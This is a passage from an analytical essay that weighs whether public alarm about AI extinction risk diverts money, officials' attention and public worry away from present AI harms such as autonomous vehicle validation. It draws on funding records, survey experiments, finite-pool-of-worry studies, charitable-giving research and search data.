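Swoboda and colleagues cite California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it overlooked dangers from smaller, specialized ones. President Biden's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud and job losses. These cases show that politicians can act on present harms while other people worry about extinction, but not that politicians did as much as they would have done without that worry. The vetoed bill still took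 up legislators' and staff members' time, and none of these examples concerns vehicles.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", but they accept that some distraction could occur. Their example is removing bias from training data, which people worried about present harms might prioritize and people worried about extinction might consider useless.

Their reconstruction omits the simplest way distraction could happen, which is that attention is limited. This argument doesn't rely on hype, executives or companies' motives, so it could be right even if none of the four alleged effects were real. Swoboda and colleagues counter that resources are not always a fixed sum and that attention to extinction may increase attention to other risks. They cite what they call suggestive evidence from a 2023 essay by Grunewald. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi test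 whether one worry displaces another among members of the public.

### Whether the two efforts share money and people

In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (2018), Krakovna, an AI researcher and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, asked which resources immediate and longer-term safety work might compete for. Her answer differs for each resource.

She largely agreed with the critics about media attention. She wrote that articles about advanced AI were mostly alarmist, and that she would be happy for the media to stop writing about superintelligence and cover the safety and ethics of existing systems instead. But she described harm mainly to her own field, because the articles had led some AI researchers to dismiss long-term risks without hearing the real arguments.

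Krakovna saw almost no competition for money between long-term and near-term AI safety, whose budgets she described as growing and barely overlapping. Most funding for the safety of advanced AI came from donors with a particular interest in it, such as Elon Musk and the foundation Open Philanthropy, who would have been unlikely to pay for safety work that applied only to present systems. The Future of Life Institute's first grant program also funded some research on current economic and legal issues.

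She was also relaxed about talent. The field was so small that it had drawn very few people away from other work, and it attracted a different kind of person. People who cared most about social justice would tend to study biased algorithms, while those who cared most about the distant future would tend to study superintelligence.

The critics' best answer on money is that donors change their minds. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, an interview-based study of a movement that tries to find where donations do the most good, describes one such change. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later led Open Philanthropy, declined to recommend a grant to an institute that studied the dangers of superintelligence. In 2015 Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority. Its staff had talked informally with researchers and investors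 worried about global catastrophes, and Karnofsky said that an open letter from the Future of Life Institute and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had changed his view.

So Krakovna was probably right about what these donors wanted in 2018, but they wanted it partly because of concern about catastrophe. Without that concern, the money would have gone somewhere else, and the interviews suggest global health. A researcher recalled that the movement had at first concentrated on global health, where it could estimate the cost of saving a life, and that counting enormous future populations made malaria and deworming programs look less valuable. If this is typical, concern about AI catastrophe took money from global health more than from nearer-term AI safety. These donors would have been especially unlikely to fund vehicle validation, because they look for neglected causes and companies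 already spend heavily on testing their own cars.

There is less evidence on talent. One graduate student in computer science told the interviewers that he had disagreed with the arguments for AI safety until he thought harder about the ethics of future generations, and then decided to work on it. A professor had stayed away because he would have lost his funding and been unable to support his students. These two accounts don't show how many others switched. Krakovna's judgment also dates from when the field was very small. By 2023, Price mentions, The Washington Post was describing elite universities such as Stanford as fixated on an AI apocalypse.

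### Access to officials

Krakovna did not consider officials' time, which matters more to vehicle oversight than donations do. Causes with separate budgets can still compete for that time, because donors can use their money to get the attention of officials whom everyone else needs too.

Lazzaro summarized a Politico investigation that found this happening in Washington in 2023. Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had one of these fellows working on AI or a closely related subject. Another fellow, in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for such positions. Critics in the Politico story feared that the fellows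 and the network behind them would divert Congress from more immediate rules for technology companies. Müller and Spielkamp still cited Heinrich's fellow as evidence of influence in 2025.

These arrangements show access but don't establish diversion. A fellow with an outside salary adds working hours to a senator's office, and if the office was short of staff, it might have done more on every AI subject. The fellow takes resources from other work only by using something an outside salary can't increase, such as the senator's time or a place on a committee's agenda. Fellows also competed with much larger efforts, since Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

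The closest connection to cars is the Senate Commerce Committee, which also had a fellow and handles both vehicle safety and parts of AI policy. Neither Lazzaro nor Müller and Spielkamp report that the fellow there delayed or changed any work on vehicles. Sætra and Danaher say the two sides could investigate how scarce regulators' attention is and might find the scarcity exaggerated. The scarcity is probably real for a committee that covers both subjects, but concern about AI catastrophe would take much less attention from an agency that deals only with cars.

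### Decisions that shape later ones

Some writers reject the idea of two competing efforts. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue that people who worry about the long term should care about today's research, policies and collaborations because these could strongly affect how things turn out later. They add that people who work on present problems could use the others' forecasts and contingency planning. Price quotes their observation that technology is often path dependent, meaning that choices made now limit later ones.

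Someone who fears an AI catastrophe would have a reason to want strict vehicle tests now. Suppose a government lets companies declare their own autonomous vehicles safe. Companies then organize their testing around that rule, and the government never hires people who can examine a safety case. If it later wants independent tests of a far more dangerous AI system, it will have no staff to review them and no experience requiring them.

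Path dependence can also support the critics. Bareis and colleagues say that the story of catastrophic AI is already creating political "lock-in effects". A government that builds its first AI institutions around the most capable models may find it hard to redirect them later. Both camps can use path dependence to argue that early choices matter, but the theory does not establish which early choices governments have made.

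Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) give a different reason to link near-term harms to existential risk. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, they argue that AI systems already in use could make existing threats to humanity worse, for example by spreading disinformation or increasing tension between powerful countries. If so, reducing those harms would also reduce existential risk. The argument applies well to disinformation and surveillance but poorly to cars, because a badly tested robotaxi can kill people without making nuclear war more likely.

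Price sees limited time and money as another reason to treat the risks together, since separate groups of specialists may work inefficiently. Sætra and Danaher offer a chemical company as a model. It has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for changes that could end its whole way of operating, and competent managers put effort into each in proportion to the risk. But one board controls the company's budget, and nobody has similar control over AI, where foundations, car companies, legislatures and safety agencies all make their own decisions.

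Cooperation may not require a common view of the risks. In *Bridging the gap*, Stix and Maas propose that the two camps adopt what lawyers call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people support the same policy for different reasons. Sætra and Danaher mention audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI as policies both camps might support, but acknowledge that some critics would refuse to cooperate. The linguist Emily Bender, for example, has said that people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms.

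### A formula for the net effect

The two sides mostly disagree about a few quantities. Let L be the new money that concern about catastrophe brings to work on catastrophic risk, f the share of L that would otherwise have gone to nearer-term AI safety, and a the share of that diverted money that vehicle validation would have received. Vehicle validation therefore loses L·f·a.

It may also gain. Research on catastrophic risk sometimes produces methods that vehicle engineers can use, and s is the value of this spillover to vehicle validation for each dollar of L. The gain is L·s, and subtracting the loss gives:

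net effect = L(s − f·a)

Suppose that L is $100 million, f is 0.2, a is 0.05 and s is 0.02. Nearer-term safety then loses $20 million, of which vehicle validation would have received $1 million. Spillover is worth $2 million, so vehicle validation ends up $1 million better off. If there is no spillover, it ends up $1 million worse off. These inputs are illustrative, and so are the others in this table, which keeps L at $100 million:

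| Assumptions | f | a | s | Net effect on vehicle validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some diversion and some spillover | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.02 | +$1 million |
| Some diversion, no spillover | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0 | −$1 million |
| Entirely separate money, some spillover | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 | +$2 million |
| All the money comes from nearer-term safety | 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 | −$3 million |
| The same, but vehicles would have received very little of it | 1 | 0.005 | 0.02 | +$1.5 million |

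Krakovna's argument about separate pies implies that f is close to zero. Her critics think it is larger. Hardly anyone in the debate discusses a, although it matters just as much for vehicles. The last two rows of the table are based on the same pessimistic assumption about f but have opposite results because a differs. If foundations would never have paid for much vehicle testing, a is small, and concern about catastrophe could seriously damage research on biased algorithms while barely affecting cars.

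In the first row, vehicle validation breaks even when s equals 0.01, or one cent of useful spillover for each dollar. That is a small amount, but spillover isn't guaranteed and may arrive years after the loss. If alarm about extinction persuades donors to give more to nearer-term safety too, f is negative and the diversion term becomes a gain. Spillover could also be negative if alarm makes lawmakers dismiss all AI safety as science fiction, as Kasirzadeh fears.

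The formula also works for officials' time, using hours instead of dollars. Suppose a committee's staff spend 1,000 hours on catastrophic risk. If they would otherwise have spent half of those hours on nearer-term AI, and a tenth of that half on vehicles, vehicle oversight loses 50 hours. Converting those hours into dollars and weighing them against a gain in research funding would be a mistake, because a new testing method is of little use to a regulator that has no time to adopt it.

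### When diversion could be justified

Suppose that spending $100 million on catastrophic risk takes $1 million from vehicle validation. Whether this is a bad trade depends on how likely a catastrophe is, how soon it could come, and how much the spending reduces the danger.

Price argues that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. He compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose seven crew members died in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned against the launch. With AI, eight billion lives could be at stake. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. He concludes that people who want to set aside the risk of extinction need much stronger proof than people who want to monitor it.

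If the $100 million lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would save roughly 8,000 lives on average, counting only people alive today. Spending $1 million on vehicle validation would be unlikely to save that many.

Richards and colleagues compare such arguments to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God, however doubtful his existence, because hell would be infinitely bad. If the possible harm is large enough, any probability above zero seems to justify any sacrifice. They say people don't live this way. An asteroid could wipe out humanity, yet governments spend little on stopping one because the chance is low and other problems are more pressing. Price answers that the comparison fails for AI because experts' probabilities are far from tiny. Müller and Spielkamp reply in effect that those probabilities are only opinions, since nobody can observe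 repeated trials of superintelligence, and that a large number of hypothetical lives can't override the rights of people living now.

Price's argument doesn't solve a further problem with my one-in-a-million figure. The figure refers to how much the money reduces the risk, which is even harder to know than the risk itself. A catastrophe could be quite likely and a particular research grant could still do nothing to prevent it. Price gives a good reason to take the danger seriously, but a donor needs more evidence to justify a specific amount.

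Lazar and colleagues distinguish important problems from urgent ones. In 2023, they thought most signatories of the extinction statement expected runaway AI to require a major scientific advance that nobody could yet foresee. If so, they argued, society should first deal with the harms it can reduce now, and build institutions that could also handle new risks later.

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* made a similar case in July 2025. It called general and superhuman intelligence remote and said there was not "a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician. It concluded that researchers with limited resources should spend most of their time on more urgent risks. Meta donates to Brookings, which says donations do not influence its work.

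That assessment of AI agents is now out of date, and the timing was disputed even then. Brookings acknowledged that it was contradicting an AI industry consensus that general intelligence would arrive by 2030 or sooner. *AI 2027*, a much-discussed forecast, assumed that AI agents would be very good at helping with AI research by the end of 2025 and would then improve themselves faster and faster.

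Many researchers were more doubtful. Brookings cited a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in which 76% of 475 researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. That result doesn't rule out a new method producing it soon. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2024 that general intelligence would take "years, maybe decades".

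These forecasts describe what AI will be able to do and don't estimate the odds that it will cause a catastrophe, but they still affect the case for waiting. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy point out that making superintelligence safe could take longer than building it. If the industry was right about 2030, it is already too late to start on a safety method that takes ten years to develop. If general intelligence is decades away, researchers could start on the same method some years from now and still finish in time.

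## Experiments on whether one worry displaces another

The simplest version of the distraction claim is that ordinary people who read about AI wiping out humanity will then care less about biased software or badly tested cars. Researchers can test this by randomly choosing who reads about extinction and then asking everyone the same questions.

### Five headlines about AI

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three such experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through the survey website Prolific. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

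In each experiment, one group read five news headlines, each with a short text, that presented AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about harms AI is causing now, and a third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. The first experiment asked about AI's "capability", meaning how likely it was that AI would cause, or be capable of causing, each problem. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this wording might mix up how probable a harm is with how serious it is, so in the second experiment they also asked about likelihood, meaning whether the outcome would happen within ten years, and impact, meaning how significant it would be if it did. The third experiment used all three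 measures.

The difference matters because distraction could change one rating without changing the others. Reading about extinction might make biased hiring software seem trivial by comparison, which would lower its impact rating, but it gives people no reason to think such software is rare.

The headlines about extinction did what they were meant to do. They raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Their effect on ratings of immediate harms was less consistent:

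| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after reading about extinction | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
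| Impact, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a result with a p-value below 0.05 as a real effect. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and about three would have p-values below 0.05 by luck, so they also calculated stricter, adjusted p-values.

Only the first change in the table, an increase, passes the stricter test. People who had read about extinction also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms. The vague wording of the capability question may explain this, since someone who has just read that AI might kill everyone could easily conclude that it can do anything.

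The fall in perceived impact is the best evidence for distraction in the three experiments. It appeared on the measure where one would most expect it, and its p-value was below 0.01 before adjustment and just above the usual cutoff afterward. A critic could fairly argue that the adjustment is strict for a hypothesis that Hoes and Gilardi had named in advance as central.

However, the larger third experiment did not find the same fall. Its p-values imply margins of error of 0.25 to 0.3 points on the ten-point ratings, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points in any of them is unlikely. The second and third experiments' results for impact differ by 0.53 points, more than chance would usually produce. Differences in design may be responsible. Half the participants in the second experiment were British, and each person rated only one statement of each kind, whereas participants in the third were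 all American and saw every statement. Averaging the two results gives a fall of about 0.16 points. If extinction headlines do make present harms seem less serious, the effect is probably small.

Participants in the third experiment thought existential risks less likely than immediate harms, but rated the impact of the two about equally. Taken literally, these ratings would make the end of humanity about as significant as misinformation and job losses, so people probably gave high numbers to anything that sounded bad. Ratings made that way would not readily show a change in priorities.

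### What five headlines can't settle

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, took these results to refute the distraction claim. It also noted that Hoes had called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when announcing them, so any bias probably ran against the finding. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that talk of distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones.

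The experiments support only a cautious conclusion. Participants read for a few minutes and answered straight away. Someone who sees such headlines every week for a year might respond differently, either because the effect builds up or because they tire of the subject. The control group had also lived through 2023, when the open letters and the extinction statement came out. The experiments therefore measured how five more headlines affect people who had already heard the warnings. They don't show what people would think if no one had issued those warnings, which is the comparison needed to test the distraction claim.

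Holding an opinion is also different from acting on it. Hoes and Gilardi asked about support for AI policies and invited people to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article concentrates on the three ratings. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built around extinction have failed to mobilize the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the danger to their own lives. Most of the team work for organizations that want more public engagement with AI. If they are right, extinction takes little of the public's energy, as well as little of its worry, away from other concerns.

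Hoes and Gilardi's article doesn't mention vehicles, so its results apply to robotaxis only if people think about crashes much as they think about bias or lost jobs.

The participants were also members of the public, who had no budgets or agendas to set. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* therefore treats the experiments only as evidence against distraction in individuals. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Both could be right, since voters might keep worrying about bias while a ministry's AI team spends the year on something else.

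### When people have to choose

People can rate every issue as highly important, so rating scales can hide how they would rank those issues against each other. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) shows how much ratings and rankings can differ. In one of its surveys, 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of human extinction should be the "very highest priority" of governments and society. In another, 251 Americans ranked eight issues by importance. Extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and reducing car crashes came last.

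Hoes and Gilardi's participants could likewise have kept rating bias as serious while moving it down their list of priorities. Coleman and colleagues came closer to testing this. They asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be this century before preventing it became society's top priority. Half first answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million. The researchers expected this comparison to make people see how much worse extinction would be, and it lowered the median answer to 9.5%, from 20% among the other half.

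All the participants then said how they would divide limited resources between preventing extinction and each of five current issues: healthcare, education, law and order, transportation and homelessness. The scale ran from −3, for strongly favoring the current issue, to +3, for strongly favoring extinction prevention. The average was 0.54 in the control group and 0.64 in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. People in the second group were more willing to call preventing extinction the top priority in principle, but they shifted almost no resources away from the current issues.

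In a further experiment with 568 participants, some received 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, which means multiplying the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be. The training didn't change their priorities either, and the two groups averaged −0.68 and −0.69. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed. But the averages in the two experiments differ by more than a point, even though the questions were nearly the same. If priorities were fixed, they should not depend so much on the sample or on which questions came first.

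These experiments dealt with extinction from any cause, including nuclear war and asteroids, and none of the five competing issues was about AI. The participants learned nothing new about any danger, and only the threshold they applied to it changed. A frightening news story might have had more effect.

In the first experiment of *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025), 783 Americans played the director of an organization and divided a hypothetical $100 million among three existential risks. They were told each risk's chance of disaster and how much the money could reduce it. Their goal was to maximize the chance of surviving all three, which is the product of the chances of surviving each one. The best plan often spends most of the money on one or two risks, but participants spread it more evenly.

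That habit would matter if officials and foundations shared it. A new risk would then tend to receive a substantial share of the money just for being listed, and older risks would get less. But all three risks in the experiment were existential, so it doesn't show how people would weigh extinction against bias or crashes. There seems to be no published experiment in which people split a budget between AI's present harms and the risk that it kills everyone. Such an experiment could show people's priorities, but it couldn't settle the distraction claim, because if the total is fixed at $100 million, any money for one purpose has to come from another. In real life, concern about a new danger may increase the total.

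### The finite pool of worry

Psychologists discussed whether worries compete long before the argument about AI. Elke Weber used the phrase "finite pool of worry" in 2006, in work on climate change. According to this hypothesis, people have limited emotional resources for worrying, so as they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. According to a rival view, affect generalization, a person frightened by one thing becomes more anxious about other things too.

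*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, by Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues (2023), used the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural experiment, because almost everyone acquired a large new worry at the same time in early 2020. In six metropolitan areas in the United States, Italy and China, the researchers tracked how much attention the news and social media gave to various threats, and surveyed residents about their own attention and worry.

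Sisco and colleagues found that as attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Their earlier poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), reports the same pattern for terrorism. They found limited evidence for a finite pool of worry but concluded that there might be a finite pool of attention.

Studies of social media have also found signs of displacement. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* linked more COVID-19 cases and deaths to fewer tweets about climate change between 2019 and 2021, and interpreted this as support for Weber's hypothesis. But people who tweet less about a subject may be just as worried about it, so a limit on attention would explain the result equally well. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19*, which analyzed nearly 24 million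 tweets, notes that surveys tend to favor the attention explanation.

The pandemic was not a controlled experiment. Lockdowns also kept climate protesters at home, for instance, which would have reduced climate coverage even if people's capacity for worry were unlimited. COVID-19 was also an immediate danger to people's families, and few readers feel that way about superintelligence, so it probably takes up less of their attention. Because extinction and algorithmic bias both concern AI, worry might spread between them more easily than between a virus and the climate. The rise that Hoes and Gilardi found in their first experiment would fit this.

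Sisco and colleagues' distinction between worry and attention helps explain how critics and defenders of extinction talk can both be partly right. Hoes and Gilardi asked every participant to rate present harms, whether or not they would have thought of those harms unprompted, so the ratings measure worry rather than attention. A limit on attention would show up in what people search for and what newspapers print. Attention probably matters more for officials, because a senator who worries about untested cars but never schedules a hearing does nothing for vehicle safety.

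### Whether gifts to one cause replace gifts to another

Donations are better recorded than worry, and economists have used those records to study whether a successful appeal for one cause reduces donations to others. An appeal can raise total giving if donors give money they would otherwise have spent on themselves. Donors may also move money from other causes, or give now what they would have given later. Over a few weeks, an early gift looks like an additional one, so researchers have to follow the same donors for months to tell them apart.

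For *Lift and Shift*, Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2017) obtained anonymous data on 107,559 British donors who gave through special charity accounts. The data covered 4.5 million gifts to more than 80,000 charities between June 2009 and July 2014. During those five years the Disasters Emergency Committee, an umbrella group of 13 large aid charities, launched six national appeals for disasters and humanitarian crises overseas. The appeals came at different times of year, so the researchers could separate their effects from seasonal habits such as giving at Christmas.

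In the first five weeks after an appeal, weekly gifts to the aid charities were nearly five times their normal level. Over 20 weeks they averaged 71% above normal and never fell below it, so the increase was not just donors giving to those charities earlier than they otherwise would have.

Gifts to all other charities rose too, by 10% in the first five weeks, but then fell below normal. Their total over the full 20 weeks was almost exactly what it would have been otherwise, because donors had brought those gifts forward. Measuring only the first five weeks would have suggested that disaster appeals increase giving to other charities, while measuring only the next five would have suggested that they reduce it.

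Total giving over the 20 weeks was almost 7% higher than normal. If the aid charities' entire gain had come from other charities, those charities would have lost 4.5%, and the data rule out a loss that large. But donations to health charities were 5% below normal over the whole period. This might be chance, since Scharf and colleagues looked at six categories of charity, or it might mean that an appeal can reduce giving to one group of charities without harming charities as a whole. Similarly, total funding for work on present AI harms could hold steady while one part of it, such as autonomous vehicle research, shrank.

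Steady gifts to other charities don't prove that donors see the causes as partners. Scharf and colleagues explain why with a model of "warm glow", the economist's name for the satisfaction people get from giving. An appeal makes each pound given to disaster relief more satisfying. Write σ for how readily donors then switch between causes, and g for how readily they give more in total. In the model, gifts to other charities fall only when:

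σ > g

If total giving grows enough, the growth hides donors' switching between causes. Scharf and colleagues inferred from the timing of gifts that the donors they studied treated disaster relief and other causes as substitutes, even though the other causes lost nothing overall. If people who give to AI safety do the same, displacement could stay hidden while their total giving grows and appear once it stops growing.

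Deryugina and Marx (2020), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, studied how American donors respond to tornadoes. Nobody can predict where a tornado will strike, so places near one can fairly be compared with places far away. The economists combined the paths of 327 deadly tornadoes from 2002 to 2017 with tax records from about 27,000 ZIP codes. They focused on households in the same state as a tornado but more than 20 miles from its path. These households had seen the news but had not suffered the damage.

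For each additional tornado death, these households gave about $2.2 million more to charity in total. The standard error is $1.09 million, so the true figure could plausibly be between about $0.1 million and $4.3 million. Deaths are a measure of how destructive a tornado was, since each additional death is associated with about $18.5 million more in property damage. Because the tax records are annual and most deadly tornadoes strike in spring, a gift shifted by only a few months would usually fall in the same year and leave that year's total unchanged.

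Charities based in the donors' own areas had no detectable loss of donations. In an earlier version of the work, Deryugina and Marx ruled out that more than 16% of the new giving had been diverted from those charities. They couldn't test whether organizations in other states lost donations. Their tax data cover only households that itemize deductions, which are about 30% of all households but make most donations by value.

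However, a humanitarian cause may compete with politics for donations even when it doesn't compete with other charities. Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues found in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?* that after foreign natural disasters, gifts to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9% over six weeks while political donations fell by 18.8%. Some of the missing political donations may have arrived after those six weeks, whereas gifts to British charities shifted earlier.

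Many laboratory experiments also find that people give less to one charity when they can give to another. Deryugina and Marx cite nine such experiments but doubt that giving in a laboratory resembles ordinary giving. They also quote a 2019 review in which Gee and Meer called the evidence "decidedly mixed" on whether people have a fixed budget for altruism. The tornado and disaster results are better evidence of ordinary giving than the laboratory results, because the donors were spending their own money and could decide how much to give in total.

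### From many donors to a few

The experiments provide little sign that talk of extinction causes the public to stop caring about present harms. This weakens the argument that such talk leads officials to relax about those harms because the public no longer cares. The results also make it unsafe to assume that money for a new cause must come from an old one.

The comparison with charity is weakest for the foundations that fund AI safety. A household that gives £50 after an earthquake can spend £50 less on restaurants, but a foundation with a fixed annual budget has to take the money from its other programs. Suppose a foundation spends $10 million of its $100 million annual budget on catastrophic risk. If it raised that spending by 71%, the increase the British aid charities received, its other programs would lose $7.1 million, or 7.9% of their money. The foundation could avoid this by drawing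 more from its endowment, but that would leave less to give away later. Only a new donor, or one who adds to the endowment, increases the total available over the long run.

Averages are also less useful when there are few donors. Among 100,000 people, some cut their other gifts and some increase them, but the total is fairly predictable. When one foundation supplies much of a field's money, the outcome depends on what its staff decide, which researchers can't learn by surveying the public.

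The nearest thing to a survey of such decision-makers comes from effective altruism, the movement whose donors fund much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, respondents divided a fixed total among causes. Those highly engaged in the movement gave 38.9% to causes aimed at the long-term future and 29.6% to causes that help people now, while the less engaged gave 29.7% and 45.8%. This pattern is consistent with displacement, but it could also arise if people who already cared about the far future are the ones who become highly engaged. The causes that help people now include global health, so most of the difference in that category may be money that would never have gone to AI ethics or road safety.

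Disaster appeals also differ from concern about AI catastrophe in how long they last. An appeal is over in weeks, and donors' habits return to normal within about three months. Concern about AI catastrophe has lasted for years, long enough for a foundation to hire specialists, close one program and open another. Those changes would not reverse on their own when news coverage declined.

Government agencies are even less like small donors. A driver who becomes worried about both robotaxis and superintelligence can worry more in total, but an agency that takes on a second subject needs more staff, whom it can't hire until a legislature provides the money. Until then, each hour its engineers spend on the new subject is taken from the old one, however strongly the public feels about both.

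## Attention, lawmaking and research: the record

Articles, bills and papers show what editors, legislators and researchers spend their time on. Some of these records begin well before 2023, when extinction from AI became a public issue, so they show whether interest in present harms fell afterwards. They can't show how much that interest would have grown without the alarm about extinction.

### Searches and followers

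Grunewald's 2023 essay, which Swoboda and colleagues cited as suggestive evidence, seems to be the first systematic attempt to test the distraction claim against records of web searches, social media followers, new policies and grants to AI ethics groups. Grunewald found many confident statements on both sides but hardly any data. The essay also compares the AI debate with environmentalism. Grunewald works in AI governance, is closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics, and discloses this in the essay.

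Grunewald used Google search data from January 2022 onward on 14 topics. Five were people known for work on present harms, such as Emily Bender and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini. Five were organizations, such as the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded to oppose biased software. The other four were algorithmic bias, AI ethics, lethal autonomous weapons and copyright.

Comparing searches before and after the alarm would not have been enough, because ChatGPT had made people curious about almost everything to do with AI. Grunewald therefore used a causal model, which is a set of assumptions about what influences what. In this model, searches for a topic such as algorithmic bias depend on interest in existential risk, on interest in AI generally, and on other causes that nobody measured. Interest in existential risk depends on interest in AI generally and on unmeasured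 causes of its own. Written as linear equations, the assumptions are:

Y = βX + γA + u

X = δA + v

Y is interest in the topic, X is interest in existential risk, A is interest in AI generally, and u and v are the unmeasured causes. If the distraction claim is right, β is negative, so more interest in existential risk leads to less interest in the topic. Grunewald measured everything in standard deviations, a unit based on how much each series normally varies. An increase of 0.3 standard deviations would move interest in a topic from the 50th to the 62nd percentile of its usual range, a fairly small change.

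| Search topic | Estimated effect of existential risk (β) | 95% interval | Change in searches after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 | −0.16 to +0.30 | −0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |

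For the other eight topics, the estimates range from −0.1 to +0.2 and every interval includes zero. Of the four clear effects, two are negative and two are positive. Grunewald identifies copyright as a possible exception to the general lack of distraction, but notes that people search for copyright for many reasons unrelated to AI. The interval for AI ethics also excludes zero, and that result is harder to discount because the topic is so close to what the critics worry about.

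The last column compares the months after the alarm with those between ChatGPT's launch and the alarm. Searches for copyright rose a great deal, even though interest in extinction reduced them by the model's estimate.

The model is reliable only if the unmeasured causes u and v are unrelated to each other. If they are related, then even with unlimited data the estimate of β settles on the wrong number:

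β + Cov(u, v) / Var(v)

If a famous scientist gave a series of interviews about both bias and extinction, searches for both would rise, and the positive covariance would make it look as if interest in extinction had raised interest in bias. Similarly, if students searched less for copyright in early summer, while extinction was in the news, a drop caused by the school calendar would look like an effect of interest in extinction. Grunewald accepts that such hidden causes probably exist and calls the evidence weak.

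The model could also easily miss a moderate loss of interest in biased software if alarm about extinction were causing one. As a check, Grunewald applied it to people who warn about extinction, whom the alarm should have made much more popular, and found little effect. The estimate was 0.3 for the computer scientist Stuart Russell, only 0.1 for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had called in Time magazine for a shutdown of AI development, and −0.1 for the researcher Paul Christiano.

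Grunewald also found that people who work on present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the alarm as before it. Bender, Meredith Whittaker and Arvind Narayanan had sudden jumps. But all three had publicly criticized the talk of extinction, so some of their new followers may have come for that criticism and not for their work on bias or surveillance. Follower totals also fall slowly when interest fades, since people who stop caring about a subject don't always unfollow anyone.

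Environmentalism offers a comparison: whether worry about climate change distracted people from air pollution, which contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide. Grunewald cites the air quality specialist Santosh Harish, who thinks it did not. Harish says rich countries turned to climate change after getting air pollution under control, and poor countries never forgot about air pollution. The share of deaths from air pollution has fallen worldwide over three decades, but Grunewald concedes that this could have happened even if climate change had been a distraction.

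### Press coverage

Newspapers have limited space and staff, so they are a better place than search engines to look for one subject displacing another. Journalists wrote more about danger after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) measures this using groups of words that evoke particular situations, such as a warning or a risk. The share of AI articles with at least one group associated with danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and language of warning became about three times as common. However, many of the later articles mentioned "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without specifying which, so the increase could have drawn attention to extinction, biased software or neither.

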